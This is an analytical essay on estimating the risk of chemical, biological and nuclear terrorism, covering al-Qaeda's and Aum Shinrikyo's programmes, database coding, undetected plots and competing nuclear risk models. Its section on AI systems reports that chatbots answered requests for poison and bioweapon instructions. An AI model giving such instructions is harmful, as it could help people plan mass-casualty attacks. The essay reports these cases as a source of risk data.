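Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was his Islamic duty. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's effort after September 2001 to find out whether al-Qaeda had such weapons, takes the statement seriously in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010). In his account, al-Qaeda's leaders wanted nuclear weapons most and large-scale biological weapons next, and kept both projects under their own control. Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran the anthrax project personally.

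After the United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001, American intelligence agencies could compare their estimates with evidence found there. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) reports that US forces found laboratories, videotapes of experiments, and writings on chemical and biological warfare in al-Qaeda's compounds. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on American intelligence, reviewed the estimates and the discoveries in 2005. The table summarises its *Case Study* of al-Qaeda.

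| Effort | Estimate before the war | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Probably had a small amount of one dangerous agent; no evidence of production | An organised programme, two years old, at several sites; it may have isolated the agent, but the reports are uncertain |
| Chemical | Small amounts of older agents; doubtful that it could cause thousands of casualties | Little that was new |
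| Nuclear | Unlikely to have a weapon or the material for one | No credible sign of either, but documents on weapon design and contacts with Pakistani scientists |

The commission does not name the biological agent. It was probably anthrax, since Mowatt-Larssen and Leitenberg both describe al-Qaeda's main biological effort as an attempt to obtain it.

Leitenberg thinks much less of the programme than the commission did. He calls it "mildly serious" and says it achieved nothing. By his account, al-Qaeda paid a Pakistani microbiologist to obtain equipment and a dangerous strain, but the microbiologist failed. The man it put in charge of the work had a bachelor's degree and had tested blood and urine samples in the Malaysian army. Leitenberg's fuller account, in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), draws on declassified documents.

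These accounts partly conflict. The commission describes two sites run by people "with special training", while Leitenberg says that the person responsible was unqualified. The commission also cites reports that al-Qaeda had isolated the agent, while Leitenberg says that the group never had a strain capable of causing disease. Both claims about the agent could be true if al-Qaeda, like Aum, had a harmless strain. The commission itself doubted the reliability of its reports, and nobody recovered a weapon, so Leitenberg's view of what the programme achieved seems to fit the evidence better. His confidence that the programme could not have gone further is harder to justify.

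Unlike Aum's biological programme, which ran its course, al-Qaeda's ended after about two years, when the war destroyed its base. Danzig and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a terrorist group needs months to make a biological weapon, but Aum worked on one during parts of five years and still failed. Two years without a weapon is therefore weak evidence about what al-Qaeda would have managed in ten. Its programme should be counted as an interrupted plot rather than a failed attempt.

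Analysts had poor information at the time, even where they turned out to be right. An official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the scale of al-Qaeda's biological programme, and might still not have understood it without a few papers found in Afghanistan. Analysts were correct in their most important judgement, that bin Laden had no nuclear weapon, but the commission found that they had reached it without any hard data. Their success there is therefore little reason to trust later judgements made the same way. In 2000, specialists in state weapons programmes had also accused terrorism specialists of exaggerating the danger, and the two groups had done little to resolve the disagreement.

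### Al-Qaeda after 2001

Mowatt-Larssen separates the leaders' own projects from the cruder plots of cells and allies around the world. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's network planned poison attacks in Europe in late 2002 and early 2003. At about the same time, a cell from Bahrain planned to release poison gas in the New York subway. Zawahiri cancelled that plan in favour of what he called "something better".

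Leitenberg dismisses the reported biological plots in Europe as spurious or trivial. Jordanian intelligence also seized trucks from the Zarqawi network in what officials described as a chemical bomb plot. According to a list of the chemicals that Leitenberg obtained, the trucks contained a very large amount of explosive and a very small amount of pesticide. Whether the plot counts as a CBRN event depends on whether the coder goes by the plotters' supposed aim or by what the trucks could have done.

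In June 2003 the American government warned of a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt a CBRN attack within two years. No such attack followed. Mowatt-Larssen lists several possible reasons: governments may have disrupted the plans, the leaders may have refused to settle for anything small, or the intelligence may have been wrong.

The two years without a known attack are some evidence against the forecast. Suppose that "high" meant 80 per cent and that a sceptic had put the chance at 5 per cent. The government would then have given no attack a 20 per cent chance and the sceptic 95 per cent, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of almost five. Someone who had thought the two equally credible would now be about 83 per cent confident in the sceptic. The calculation assumes that any attempt would have become public, and the government had forecast an attempt rather than a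 success. If officials stopped one in secret, the warning may have been right.

### Placing both groups in the stage table

In *Does Intent Equal Capability?*, Salama and Hansell (2005) asked whether al-Qaeda's ability to use such weapons matched its intent. The stages separate intent from capability. In the table below, "mass casualties" means more than 50 people killed or injured, including those with minor injuries.

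| Programme | Intent | Acquisition | Production | Use | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Yes | Doubtful | Only harmless material | Yes | No |
| Aum, chemical | Yes | Yes | In a laboratory, not the factory | Yes | Twice |
| Al-Qaeda, biological | Yes | Disputed | No known weapon | No | No |
| Al-Qaeda, chemical | Yes | Yes | Probably small amounts | Tests on animals | No |
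| Al-Qaeda, nuclear | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows and the biological row for al-Qaeda cover the leadership's programmes in Afghanistan, not the later plots of its allies. Leitenberg also mentions attacks with commercial pesticides on girls' schools in Afghanistan, but attributes them to either al-Qaeda or the Taliban.

The Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks both pass the threshold of 50 people because it includes minor injuries. Under the Californian and New York definition, which requires death or serious injury, Tokyo would probably still qualify, but Matsumoto might not. Both attacks killed far fewer than the 10,000 people in Righetti's definition.

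Aum's biological programme is the hardest to code because it apparently reached use without completing acquisition. Under START's coding rules, a cult that sprays a harmless liquid, believing it to be a biological weapon, is coded as having acquired, produced and used one. The rules are reasonable for measuring how often people try to attack, but they make acquisition look easier than it is and record the failure at a later stage than the one where it occurred.

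If START's 28 biological attacks include six by Aum (the botulinum series of 1990, the two anthrax series of 1993 and the three later attempts), coding those six as failed acquisitions would leave 22 attacks among 132 biological events. The share of events that reached an attack would fall from 21 to 17 per cent. The chance of mass casualties among the remaining attacks would rise slightly to compensate, so both rates have to come from the same coding.

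### One group, two programmes or dozens of events

Nakagawa wrote to Danzig that the 20 to 40 releases of 1990 could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as no attack because the material was not a weapon. He counted repeated uses of the same weapon, from the same laboratory and against the same target, as one attack. He listed 12 chemical attacks from 1993 to 1995.

The next table shows how often Aum caused mass casualties, measured by each unit. The row for series adds the six biological series to Nakagawa's 12 chemical attacks. The row for releases uses his estimates, but counts the releases from the Tokyo building as one because he gives no number for them.

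| Unit | Cases | Cases with mass casualties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Programme | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Chemical attack for which a court convicted Asahara | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Series of attacks | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Single release | 46 to 76 | 2 | 3 to 4% |

The row for convictions is based on court records. According to the Ministry of Justice, prosecutors limited the number of charges against Asahara to speed up his trial. He was convicted in 13 cases, which included six chemical attacks and the sarin factory but no biological release. A researcher who relied on these records would miss Aum's biological programme and conclude that a third of its chemical attacks caused mass casualties.

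Every share in the table is correct for its own unit. A group rate is useful for estimating how often a group like Aum will eventually succeed, and a rate per release for estimating how bad a known release will be. Mixing the units can produce a very large error. If all 44 cult events in Binder's data were Aum's, that would be 1.26 events a year over 35 years. Multiplying that figure by the group rate of 100 per cent predicts 1.26 mass-casualty attacks a year, which is 22 times Aum's actual rate of 0.057 (two attacks in 35 years).

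START's data include 27 cult attacks, more than the 18 series but fewer than the 46 to 76 releases. Aum made at least 34 biological releases by Nakagawa's estimates, but the database has only 28 biological attacks for the whole world, so the coders must have grouped many of Aum's releases or not known about them. The cult category may also include groups other than Aum, so the figures below show the largest effect that recounting Aum could have.

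| Treatment of the 44 cult events | Attacks among all cases | Share that reached an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 44 separate events | 284 of 593 | 47.9% |
| Two programmes, both reaching use | 259 of 551 | 47.0% |
| One group | 258 of 550 | 46.9% |
| Left out | 257 of 549 | 46.8% |

The choice of unit makes almost no difference to the worldwide share, because the other events outnumber the cult ones by more than twelve to one and cults were only moderately more likely to reach an attack. It matters a great deal for the cult figure of 61 per cent (27 of 44). If most of those events are Aum's, the figure mainly describes how often one organisation in 1990s Japan went through with its plans, rather than how cults in general behave.

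Leaving out Aum also has a large effect at the last stage, which has the fewest cases. The earlier calculation assumed five mass-casualty attacks in 35 years, or 0.143 a year. If two of them were Matsumoto and Tokyo, excluding Aum would lower the rate by 40 per cent, to 0.086. The rate is also more uncertain than it would be if the five attacks were independent, because groups arise at random and one group can carry out several attacks. If one group carried out two attacks and three others carried out one each, the relative error rises from 45 to 53 per cent.

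Counting single releases can also make a little evidence look like a lot. Suppose an analyst starts with every success rate equally likely and learns that none of Aum's biological releases caused mass casualties. If the releases are treated as independent trials, the analyst could be 95 per cent confident that the chance per release was below about 8 per cent for 34 releases, or 5 per cent for 64. If the whole programme is treated as one trial, the same calculation puts the limit for a programme at 78 per cent. The limits apply to different units, but the first calculation does assume much more evidence than the second. Repeated releases of harmless material add no information about what a working weapon would do. Aum's biological record contains two failures to obtain a dangerous agent, one with botulinum and one with anthrax.

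### Skill, secrecy and the choices of leaders

Aum is unusually informative about the role of skill because the same leaders paid for both programmes at around the same time. Money, motive and police attention were similar, so they can't easily explain why the chemical programme succeeded and the biological one failed. But the scientists were different. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry and worked within his field, while Endo had trained as a virologist but worked with bacteria.

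Danzig and colleagues accept that this mismatch mattered, but they think the main reason was that a competent chemist can learn much of what is needed from publications, whereas biology depends more on practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the first edition, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). They also note that Aum had a fairly good idea of how strong its chemical weapons were but never knew whether its biological ones worked. Al-Qaeda's choice of a medical technician fits this explanation. But one chemist and two unsuitable biologists are too few to separate the effect of the field's difficulty from the effect of the people's ability.

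The need for secrecy made the lack of skill worse. About a dozen people in Aum's inner circle carried out the attacks and did most of the important work. When Aum needed a bacteriologist, it chose whichever trusted member seemed closest to the job, whereas a company would have advertised. Nobody independent could check the results, so Endo could blame the spraying equipment while others blamed the bacteria. Al-Qaeda's leaders also kept their most ambitious projects from the rest of the organisation. Secrecy therefore probably lowers the chance of interdiction and raises the chance of technical failure. An analyst who modelled a more secretive group by changing only one of these rates would misjudge the result.

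Rank had a similar effect within Aum. Endo's position, which he owed largely to his religious standing and fundraising, kept his programme going after repeated failures. Tsuchiya, a junior member, objected to a production method he thought inferior, but his superiors overruled him. Asahara demanded results quickly and changed priorities without explanation. "All our activities simply depended on Asahara's mood," Nakagawa told his interviewers. A conversion rate can describe the average result of such decisions, but it would not have helped predict when Asahara would restart a programme.

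Al-Qaeda's leaders may have prevented attacks that its members could have carried out. Mowatt-Larssen argues that the group chose weapons for the damage they would do to particular targets, not for how easy they were to obtain. He thinks its leaders were less likely to use weapons that were easier to obtain, contrary to what analysts usually assume, and cites the cancelled attack in New York.

His argument explains well why there were no small attacks, but it doesn't show that a large one was likely. If leaders reject every weapon they can get and can't get the ones they want, both small and large attacks will be rare. The cancelled plot also shows that the rate at which groups use the weapons they possess depends partly on their leaders' preferences. New leaders with lower standards could raise that rate suddenly, without any gain in skill that an outside observer could detect.

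### What Aum's failures imply

Aum's biological programme is often taken as reassurance. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that it failed despite impressive resources and dedicated personnel. The police barely interfered, even after they found an Aum badge in the murdered lawyer's home. If a rich group with scientists, property and years of little interference could not make one person ill, a small cell under surveillance should have a much lower chance. Leitenberg broadly agrees, and in 2018 judged the threat from all four types of weapon to be very low.

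Bleek adds that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. He argues that even with a dangerous strain, Aum would probably have struggled to grow it, to avoid infecting its own members and to expose many other people. If the conversion rates at those later stages were close to zero, a 100 per cent chance of acquiring a dangerous strain would not have helped Aum much. His argument is plausible, but Aum never tested the later stages with a working agent, so the record contains no direct measurement of those rates.

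People also cite Aum as an example of persistence. The group moved from botulinum to anthrax and then to sarin, redesigned its equipment after failures, and continued despite accidents that injured its own members. About four years after its first failed releases, it killed eight people in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues therefore warn against taking comfort from such groups' incompetence, and compare the danger to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. Bleek similarly suggests that failed attacks may be early signs of more successful ones.

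These conclusions are compatible because the failures are evidence that each try is unlikely to succeed, and the persistence is evidence that some groups try many times. If each new approach had a 10 per cent chance of leading to mass casualties, a group that gave up after one would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and a group that went through three would succeed 27 per cent of the time. Aum succeeded with its third approach, but by switching to a different kind of weapon. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence that a sixth year of biological work would have gone better than the first five, especially since its members repeatedly scaled up production without establishing that the product worked.

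The number of attempts depended on resources and refuge as well as determination. Aum could keep trying after failures because it had millions of dollars and its own land, which the police rarely inspected. Al-Qaeda had a similar refuge in Afghanistan until 2001, as Islamic State later did in Mosul. An analyst who expected a cell of three people in a rented flat to make as many attempts as Aum would overestimate the danger. Applying the failure rate of Aum's biological programme to a group with an experienced bacteriologist would probably underestimate it.

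Neither lesson gives an attack rate without an estimate of how many such groups exist, and Aum's history shows how hard that number is to observe. By Nakagawa's estimates, the group had made at least 35 biological and chemical releases by the evening before the Matsumoto attack, and outsiders had apparently recognised none of them.

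## Plots that never enter the record

Aum's failed releases became public because the group later killed people and its members stood trial. If Aum had disbanded in 1991, its failed releases might still be unknown. Databases miss failed plots more often than attacks, because an attack usually leaves victims and witnesses. As a result, recorded attempt rates are too low and recorded conversion rates are too high.

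### When the two errors cancel

In an invented example, 100 groups try to acquire a weapon over ten years. Thirty succeed, and ten of those carry out an attack. The further a group gets, the more likely its case is to become public.

| Furthest stage reached | Real cases | Share that becomes public | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition attempt | 70 | 20% | 14 |
| Acquisition | 20 | 50% | 10 |
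| Attack | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 34 |

An analyst working from the record would estimate 3.4 attempts a year, when the true rate is 10. The analyst would also estimate that 59 per cent of groups acquire a weapon (20 of 34) instead of 30 per cent, and that 50 per cent of those go on to attack instead of 33 per cent. The estimated attack rate would still be correct, since 3.4 × 0.59 × 0.5 and 10 × 0.3 × 0.33 both give about one attack a year. The missing failures lower the attempt rate by the same factor as they raise the share of attempts that end in an attack.

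This works only if the record includes every attack. If it missed two of the ten, the estimated attack rate would be a fifth too low. Mass-casualty attacks rarely go unnoticed, although investigators could mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. Attacks that harm nobody are much easier to miss.

The errors also no longer cancel when an analyst applies a conversion rate from the record elsewhere, or asks what would happen if a new tool changed a conversion rate. The next table continues the example and assumes that plotters in the second country are as capable as those in the first.

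| Attacks to predict | Using the record | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same place, same ten years | 34 × 29% = 10 | 100 × 10% = 10 |
| Another country, where police detect all 50 attempts | 50 × 29% = 15 | 50 × 10% = 5 |
| Same place, with a tool that doubles the share of armed groups that attack | 34 × 59% × 100% = 20 | 100 × 30% × 67% = 20 |
| Same place, with a tool that lets every group acquire a weapon | 34 × 50% = 17 | 100 × 33% = 33 |

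In the second country the prediction is three times too high, because the analyst applies an inflated conversion rate to a complete count of attempts. For the tool that guarantees acquisition, the prediction is too low. The analyst expects seven extra attacks instead of 23, because the tool helps groups that now fail at acquisition, and most of those groups are missing from the record. A tool that multiplies a conversion rate by a known factor causes no error, because the number of attacks rises by the same factor in both calculations.

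### Evidence that plots are missing

Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant toxin, in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of public incidents.

Those experts may have had access to cases that outsiders cannot check. They were also counting intentions, which should outnumber incidents even if every incident were recorded. The percentages in the database of criminal cases that Binder describes imply about 20 ricin events worldwide, mostly between 2014 and 2023. If the United States had the same share of these as of all criminal events in the database, it had about 12, or a little over one a year. A systematic search therefore seems to find several times as many cases as the public list, but far fewer than the experts believe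 exist.

Many foiled plots may never reach a national record. State and local agencies do not have to report ideologically motivated crimes they have dealt with themselves, according to a 2022 FBI document quoted by Righetti, whereas nuclear plant owners must report certain failures. The police may also choose not to publicise a case.

All 22 anti-abortion events in START's main database are attacks, which is a more direct sign that failed plots are missing. If each plot independently had the same 48 per cent chance of reaching an attack as recorded plots in general, the probability that all 22 would do so is less than 1 in 10 million. These attacks may have been easy to carry out, but even if the true rate were 90 per cent, all 22 plots would reach an attack only about one time in ten.

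How cases come to light probably explains much of the pattern. START's separate database of people contains only two anti-abortion offenders, so most of the 22 attacks probably entered the record because of what happened to the target, even though no one identified the attacker. A plot abandoned earlier would have left neither a victim nor a suspect. The 60 events of unknown ideology also fit this explanation, since 75 per cent of them were attacks, compared with 45 per cent of the rest.

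Jihadist plots in the United States look very different, perhaps because the police have searched for them so hard. In *Jihadist Plots in the United States*, Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson (2017) identified 109 plots between 1993 and early 2016. Most were foiled, and only 13 (12 per cent) succeeded. The count includes plots involving any kind of violence, so this rate isn't directly comparable with START's figures for CBRN weapons, but it shows how low a success rate can be when failures are recorded.

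Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Binder thinks the United States is over-represented in START's data on people mainly because its justice system is relatively open. If open courts reveal failed plots, attacks should make up a smaller share of recorded events in countries with open courts. The share is 39 per cent in the United States and at most 29 per cent in Britain, compared with 84 per cent in Cambodia and 96 per cent in China. But Russia doesn't fit this pattern, with a share of only 26 per cent, and the high shares in Cambodia and China may have other explanations, because Cambodia had an insurgency and one group accounts for nearly all of China's events.

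Abandoned plots are probably the hardest to find, since neither an attack nor an arrest draws attention to them. START knows of only 32. Binder suggests that many people who carried out conventional attacks may have considered CBRN weapons first, though nobody has shown this.

Undercover agents may also have helped create some of the recorded failed plots, as when they supplied the fake bomb in New York. Including such plots raises the attempt rate and lowers the conversion rate, the opposite of what missing failures do.

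### Correcting the count

If an analyst can estimate what share of failed plots becomes public, the correction is simple:

corrected conversion rate = attacks / (attacks + recorded failures / share of failures recorded)

START's main database has 284 attacks and 309 events that stopped earlier. The next table assumes that it includes every attack.

| Share of failures recorded | Plots per year | Share reaching attack | Share of biological plots reaching attack |
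|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 48% | 21% |
| One in two | 26 | 31% | 12% |
| One in ten | 96 | 8% | 3% |

The number of attacks is the same in every row, but the conversion rate varies by a factor of almost six for all plots and eight for biological ones. This range is far wider than the credible intervals calculated from the recorded cases alone, which account for chance but not for missing cases.

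The share of failed plots that becomes public is difficult to estimate. One approach is to compare two independently compiled lists, a method ecologists use to count animals. If one list has 30 plots, another has 20, and 15 appear on both, then the first list contains three quarters of the plots on the second. If it also contains three quarters of all plots, there were 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so five are missing from both.

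Kaplan's study of plot durations shows why a second list helps. He found 26 plots against Americans through a database of federal terrorism prosecutions and nine more through a separate study, so the database alone would have missed about a quarter of his cases. But lists of plots are seldom independent. If both draw on the same newspapers and court records, they will share many cases and omit the same ones, and an estimate of the total based on their overlap will be too low. Such an estimate also excludes plots that had no chance of appearing on either list.

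### Inferring undetected plots from police work

Kaplan's queueing model, in which undercover agents search for plots and then work to stop them, takes another approach. It infers the number of undetected plots from the attacks that occur and the plots that agents stop. When the numbers are stable, every new plot must eventually end in one of these two ways:

new plots per year = a × U + r × D

U is the number of undetected plots under way, and D is the number that agents have detected but not yet stopped. Each undetected plot leads to attacks at a rate of a per year, and each busy agent stops detected plots at a rate of r per year. In Kaplan's example of 100 new plots a year, a is 1, r is 4, U is 40 and D is 15, so 1 × 40 = 40 plots end in attacks each year and 4 × 15 = 60 are stopped, for a total of 100.

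An agency can count attacks and interdictions, so it can work backwards:

undetected plots = attacks per year × average years needed to carry one out

Kaplan estimates the number of undetected plots using data on suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007. On average, attackers carried out 19 bombings a year and the authorities stopped another 66, so the authorities stopped 78 per cent of the 85 plots begun each year. He assumes that an attack takes three months to prepare, which implies 19 × 0.25, or about five, undetected plots at any time. If preparation took six months, the estimate would double.

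This calculation needs a reasonable number of attacks. When there are few, the agency could use a second equation in the model:

detections per year = d × U × number of free agents

Here d is the chance per year that one free agent finds a particular plot. In the example of 100 plots, d is 0.1 and 15 agents are free. With 60 detections a year, U is 60 / (0.1 × 15), which is again 40. This calculation doesn't require any attacks, which would make it attractive for CBRN weapons. But Kaplan's method of estimating d starts from a value of U based on attacks. An agency with almost no attacks to learn from would have to use a value of d estimated from another kind of plot, such as bombings, and that value might not fit CBRN plots.

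In the same example, an agency can learn little about the number of undetected plots from how many of its agents are busy. Two additional busy agents imply roughly one additional undetected plot, but knowing the number of busy agents reduces the typical error in the estimate only from 6.8 plots to 6.7.

False leads add to the uncertainty. In the Israeli illustration, Kaplan assumes that there are 50 teams of agents and informants and that only a tenth of the plots they pursue are real. On average, four teams are then following real plots and 37 are following false ones, and the agency cannot tell at the time which are which.

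The estimate also lags when the rate of new plots changes. In one simulation, Kaplan raised the rate from 100 to 150 a year without the agency's knowledge. After a year, the agency put the rate at only about 125 and expected 56 undetected plots when there were about 64.

The most serious gap for estimating conversion rates is that the model leaves out abandoned plots, as Kaplan's count of American plots did. If plotters gave up undetected plots as often as they carried them out, the example would have 140 new plots a year instead of 100, and the share ending in an attack would fall from 40 to 29 per cent. The numbers of attacks and interdictions would be the same in both cases, so they could not be used to detect the difference.

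START recorded 28 biological attacks in 35 years. Assuming each took a year to prepare, the model gives an average of 0.8 undetected plots worldwide at any time. The estimate covers only plots that would end in an attack if nobody intervened. It excludes people who try for a while and then stop, who are the most likely to be missing from the record.

### Why elaborate plots fail more often

American terrorist incidents have failed more often when they involved more preparatory acts, longer planning periods or more sophisticated plans. Six or more preparatory acts preceded 56 per cent of the most sophisticated attacks, compared with 15 per cent of the least sophisticated.

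The simplest explanation is that each act gives someone another chance to notice the plot. If each act had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to detection, the police would discover 10 per cent of plots with two acts and 46 per cent of plots with twelve. Complicated plans also have more steps that can fail without any police involvement.

Elaborate plots appear to fail more often than simple ones, perhaps partly because of how researchers collect cases. A simple plot that fails after one or two acts may leave no trace, so successful plots are overrepresented among the simple ones on record. Investigators may also document more acts when they have watched a suspect for months and need evidence for a trial. Both effects would contribute to the apparent difference even if the true failure rates were equal.

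Group size matters for the same reasons. Fifty-four per cent of incidents planned by one person involved two or fewer preparatory acts, while 52 per cent of those planned by four or more people involved at least six. Righetti cites research in which lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. Individuals' failed plots are therefore probably more likely to be missing from the record than those of groups, so a single correction for all plotters would be wrong. The research on lone attackers also covers only people who eventually came to the authorities' attention.

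CBRN plots usually need more preparation than a shooting or stabbing, so a larger share of the serious ones may become public. People who lose interest after a few weeks would be no more likely to enter the record. Missing cases are probably concentrated at the earliest stages, which makes the estimated conversion rate from intent to acquisition the least reliable in the chain.

### Dangerous requests to AI systems

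AI companies can sometimes see people in the early stages of a plot, before any purchase or arrest. Their reports of dangerous requests are a new source of data on possible precursors, but it is hard to tell which requests are real attempts.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in July 2026 found that hundreds of users had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT since the previous summer how to build biological weapons or make poisons. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) records that OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. Some of the users may have been dangerous and others merely curious or testing the system, but without a referral the police have no reason to find out which.

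Requests should not be counted as attempts, because a far smaller share of them must lead to attacks. Nobody has measured that share. In START's data, 21 per cent of biological plots reached an attack. If 300 people a year made requests and the same percentage went on to attack, there would be 64 attacks a year, but START recorded 28 in 35 years.

OpenAI has since reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many referrals involved CBRN weapons rather than other threats of violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report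 in 2027.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, describes five biological research projects that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

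Neither number is an attempt rate. The five cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work is. The 35 efforts are projects active during one month, so multiplying by 12 to get an annual figure would count long projects several times. These efforts also involve state institutions, which START's databases exclude.

Counting accounts instead of projects is also unreliable, because many people can share one account and one person can use several. One account in Anthropic's cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, an operator regained access within days of a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that covers violations of every kind.

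No company sees everything a user does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people may use different models at different points in an operation. Adding the companies' totals would then count some people twice and still miss those who only ran models on their own computers.

The requests that companies recognise may also come from the less capable plotters. Anthropic argues that openly stated malice often indicates an unsophisticated user, because a skilled one can present the same work as legitimate research. Missing the most capable people would make a conversion rate estimated from flagged requests too low, whereas rates estimated from plot databases are too high because failed plots are missing.

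A change in the number of requests could still be an early warning if the detection rules and the number of users stayed about the same, but those conditions are unlikely to hold at present. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a surge in queries about toxins after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in 2025. More people may have wanted this information, or the same people may have asked more often because the answers had improved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced stricter limits on what ChatGPT tells users whose recent chats show warning signs of violence, which could change both what people ask and what OpenAI flags.

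More detailed reporting would help. Anthropic already separates its child-safety reports by type, and those for the first half of 2026 included 12,614 matches to known images and 2,018 newly identified images. Weapons figures could similarly separate general questions from sustained efforts and, where possible, count people instead of accounts. The most useful addition would be the outcome of each referral. If the police reported how many of the people referred to them had tried to obtain materials, analysts could begin to estimate how often requests lead to acquisition attempts.

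## Estimating stages for which there is little or no record

Better reporting could show how often early interest in a weapon turns into an attempt, but it can't help with stages that nobody has completed. No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon, and none is known to have started an epidemic that killed thousands of people. Analysts estimate conversion rates for those stages from judgement, rates for other kinds of events, or curves fitted to smaller attacks.

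### Two estimates of nuclear terrorism

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes that a small number of groups want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one. In any year, each group may make a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one by one of four routes, each with its own chance of success. Bunn considers the example values below plausible and invites readers to substitute their own.

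| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with help from insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An attempt therefore has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a weapon or material. Bunn puts the chance of turning this into a working weapon at 40 per cent, and the chance of then delivering and detonating it at 70 per cent. The chance that one attempt ends in an attack is

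0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

Two groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year, make 0.6 attempts a year on average. The yearly probability of an attack is then

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

or 3.4 per cent, which comes to 29 per cent over ten years. Halving both the chance of acquisition and the chance of building a working weapon would lower the ten-year figure to 8 per cent.

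Only the attempt rate has much of a record. Bunn counts three to six known acquisition attempts in the previous 15 years. If two groups were active for most of that time, each made an attempt in 10 to 20 per cent of years. He uses 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would give a ten-year probability of 11 to 21 per cent.

The success rates are much harder to check. Every known attempt failed, but six attempts that each had a 20 per cent chance of obtaining material would all fail about a quarter of the time. The record is also compatible with a chance of 1 per cent. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, point out that the black-market figures rest on only two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained nuclear material. Bunn concedes that 20 per cent may look too high for the black market, given how often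 people have tried to sell worthless items as bomb material. He also notes that no known case of stolen material seems to have involved a real buyer, although thieves with real buyers may be the ones who don't get caught.

Bunn also uses the model to compare policies, but one comparison contains a mistake. He assumes that better counter-terrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 per cent, and reports that this lowers the ten-year probability from 29 to 9.4 per cent. But the calculation starts from 0.034, the yearly probability of an attack, instead of 0.056, the probability per attempt. The correct result is about 15 per cent. His example of better security at nuclear sites gives 14 per cent, so the two policies are about equally effective in the model, although the published figures make counter-terrorism look clearly better.

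John Mueller reached a very different conclusion in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, which Issues in Science and Technology published in 2010. He lists 20 obstacles on the route he considers most promising for terrorists, which is to build a bomb from stolen material. The group has to corrupt insiders who might betray it, move the material across borders, keep a skilled team together in secret and get a heavy weapon to its target. Mueller first gives the terrorists a 50 per cent chance at each obstacle, which he thinks is far too generous:

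0.5^20 = about 1 in 1,050,000

With a one in three chance at each obstacle, the result is about 1 in 3.5 billion. Both figures are chances per attempt, and Bunn's is almost 60,000 times the higher of the two.

Mueller's estimate is low because it multiplies the odds for 20 obstacles, not because the odds at any one are especially poor. Three obstacles at 50 per cent each would give 12.5 per cent, more than double Bunn's figure of 5.6 per cent. To get Bunn's figure from 20 obstacles, a group would need an average chance of 87 per cent at each. A group that has already passed ten obstacles would probably face better than even odds at the eleventh, because getting past many of the obstacles depends on the same qualities, such as secrecy, money and loyalty. Multiplying 20 equal chances therefore makes the answer too low, as it does whenever groups differ in skill.

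Broad steps, by contrast, make it easy to overlook things that could go wrong. Bunn's estimate of a 40 per cent chance of building a working weapon covers everything from recruiting specialists to hiding a workshop, and the figure does not show how many possible failures he considered.

Mueller and Bunn also disagree about how hard it is to build a bomb. Mueller cites two Swiss physicists who thought a group without state support could hardly do it, and a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos who called the idea far-fetched. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study which concluded that a small group with the material could potentially make a crude bomb. In his model, the chance of success at this step is 40 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would reduce the ten-year chance of an attack from 29 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Even then, the chance per attempt would be more than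 1,000 times Mueller's higher figure, so the number of obstacles explains more of the gap between their estimates than the difficulty of building a bomb does.

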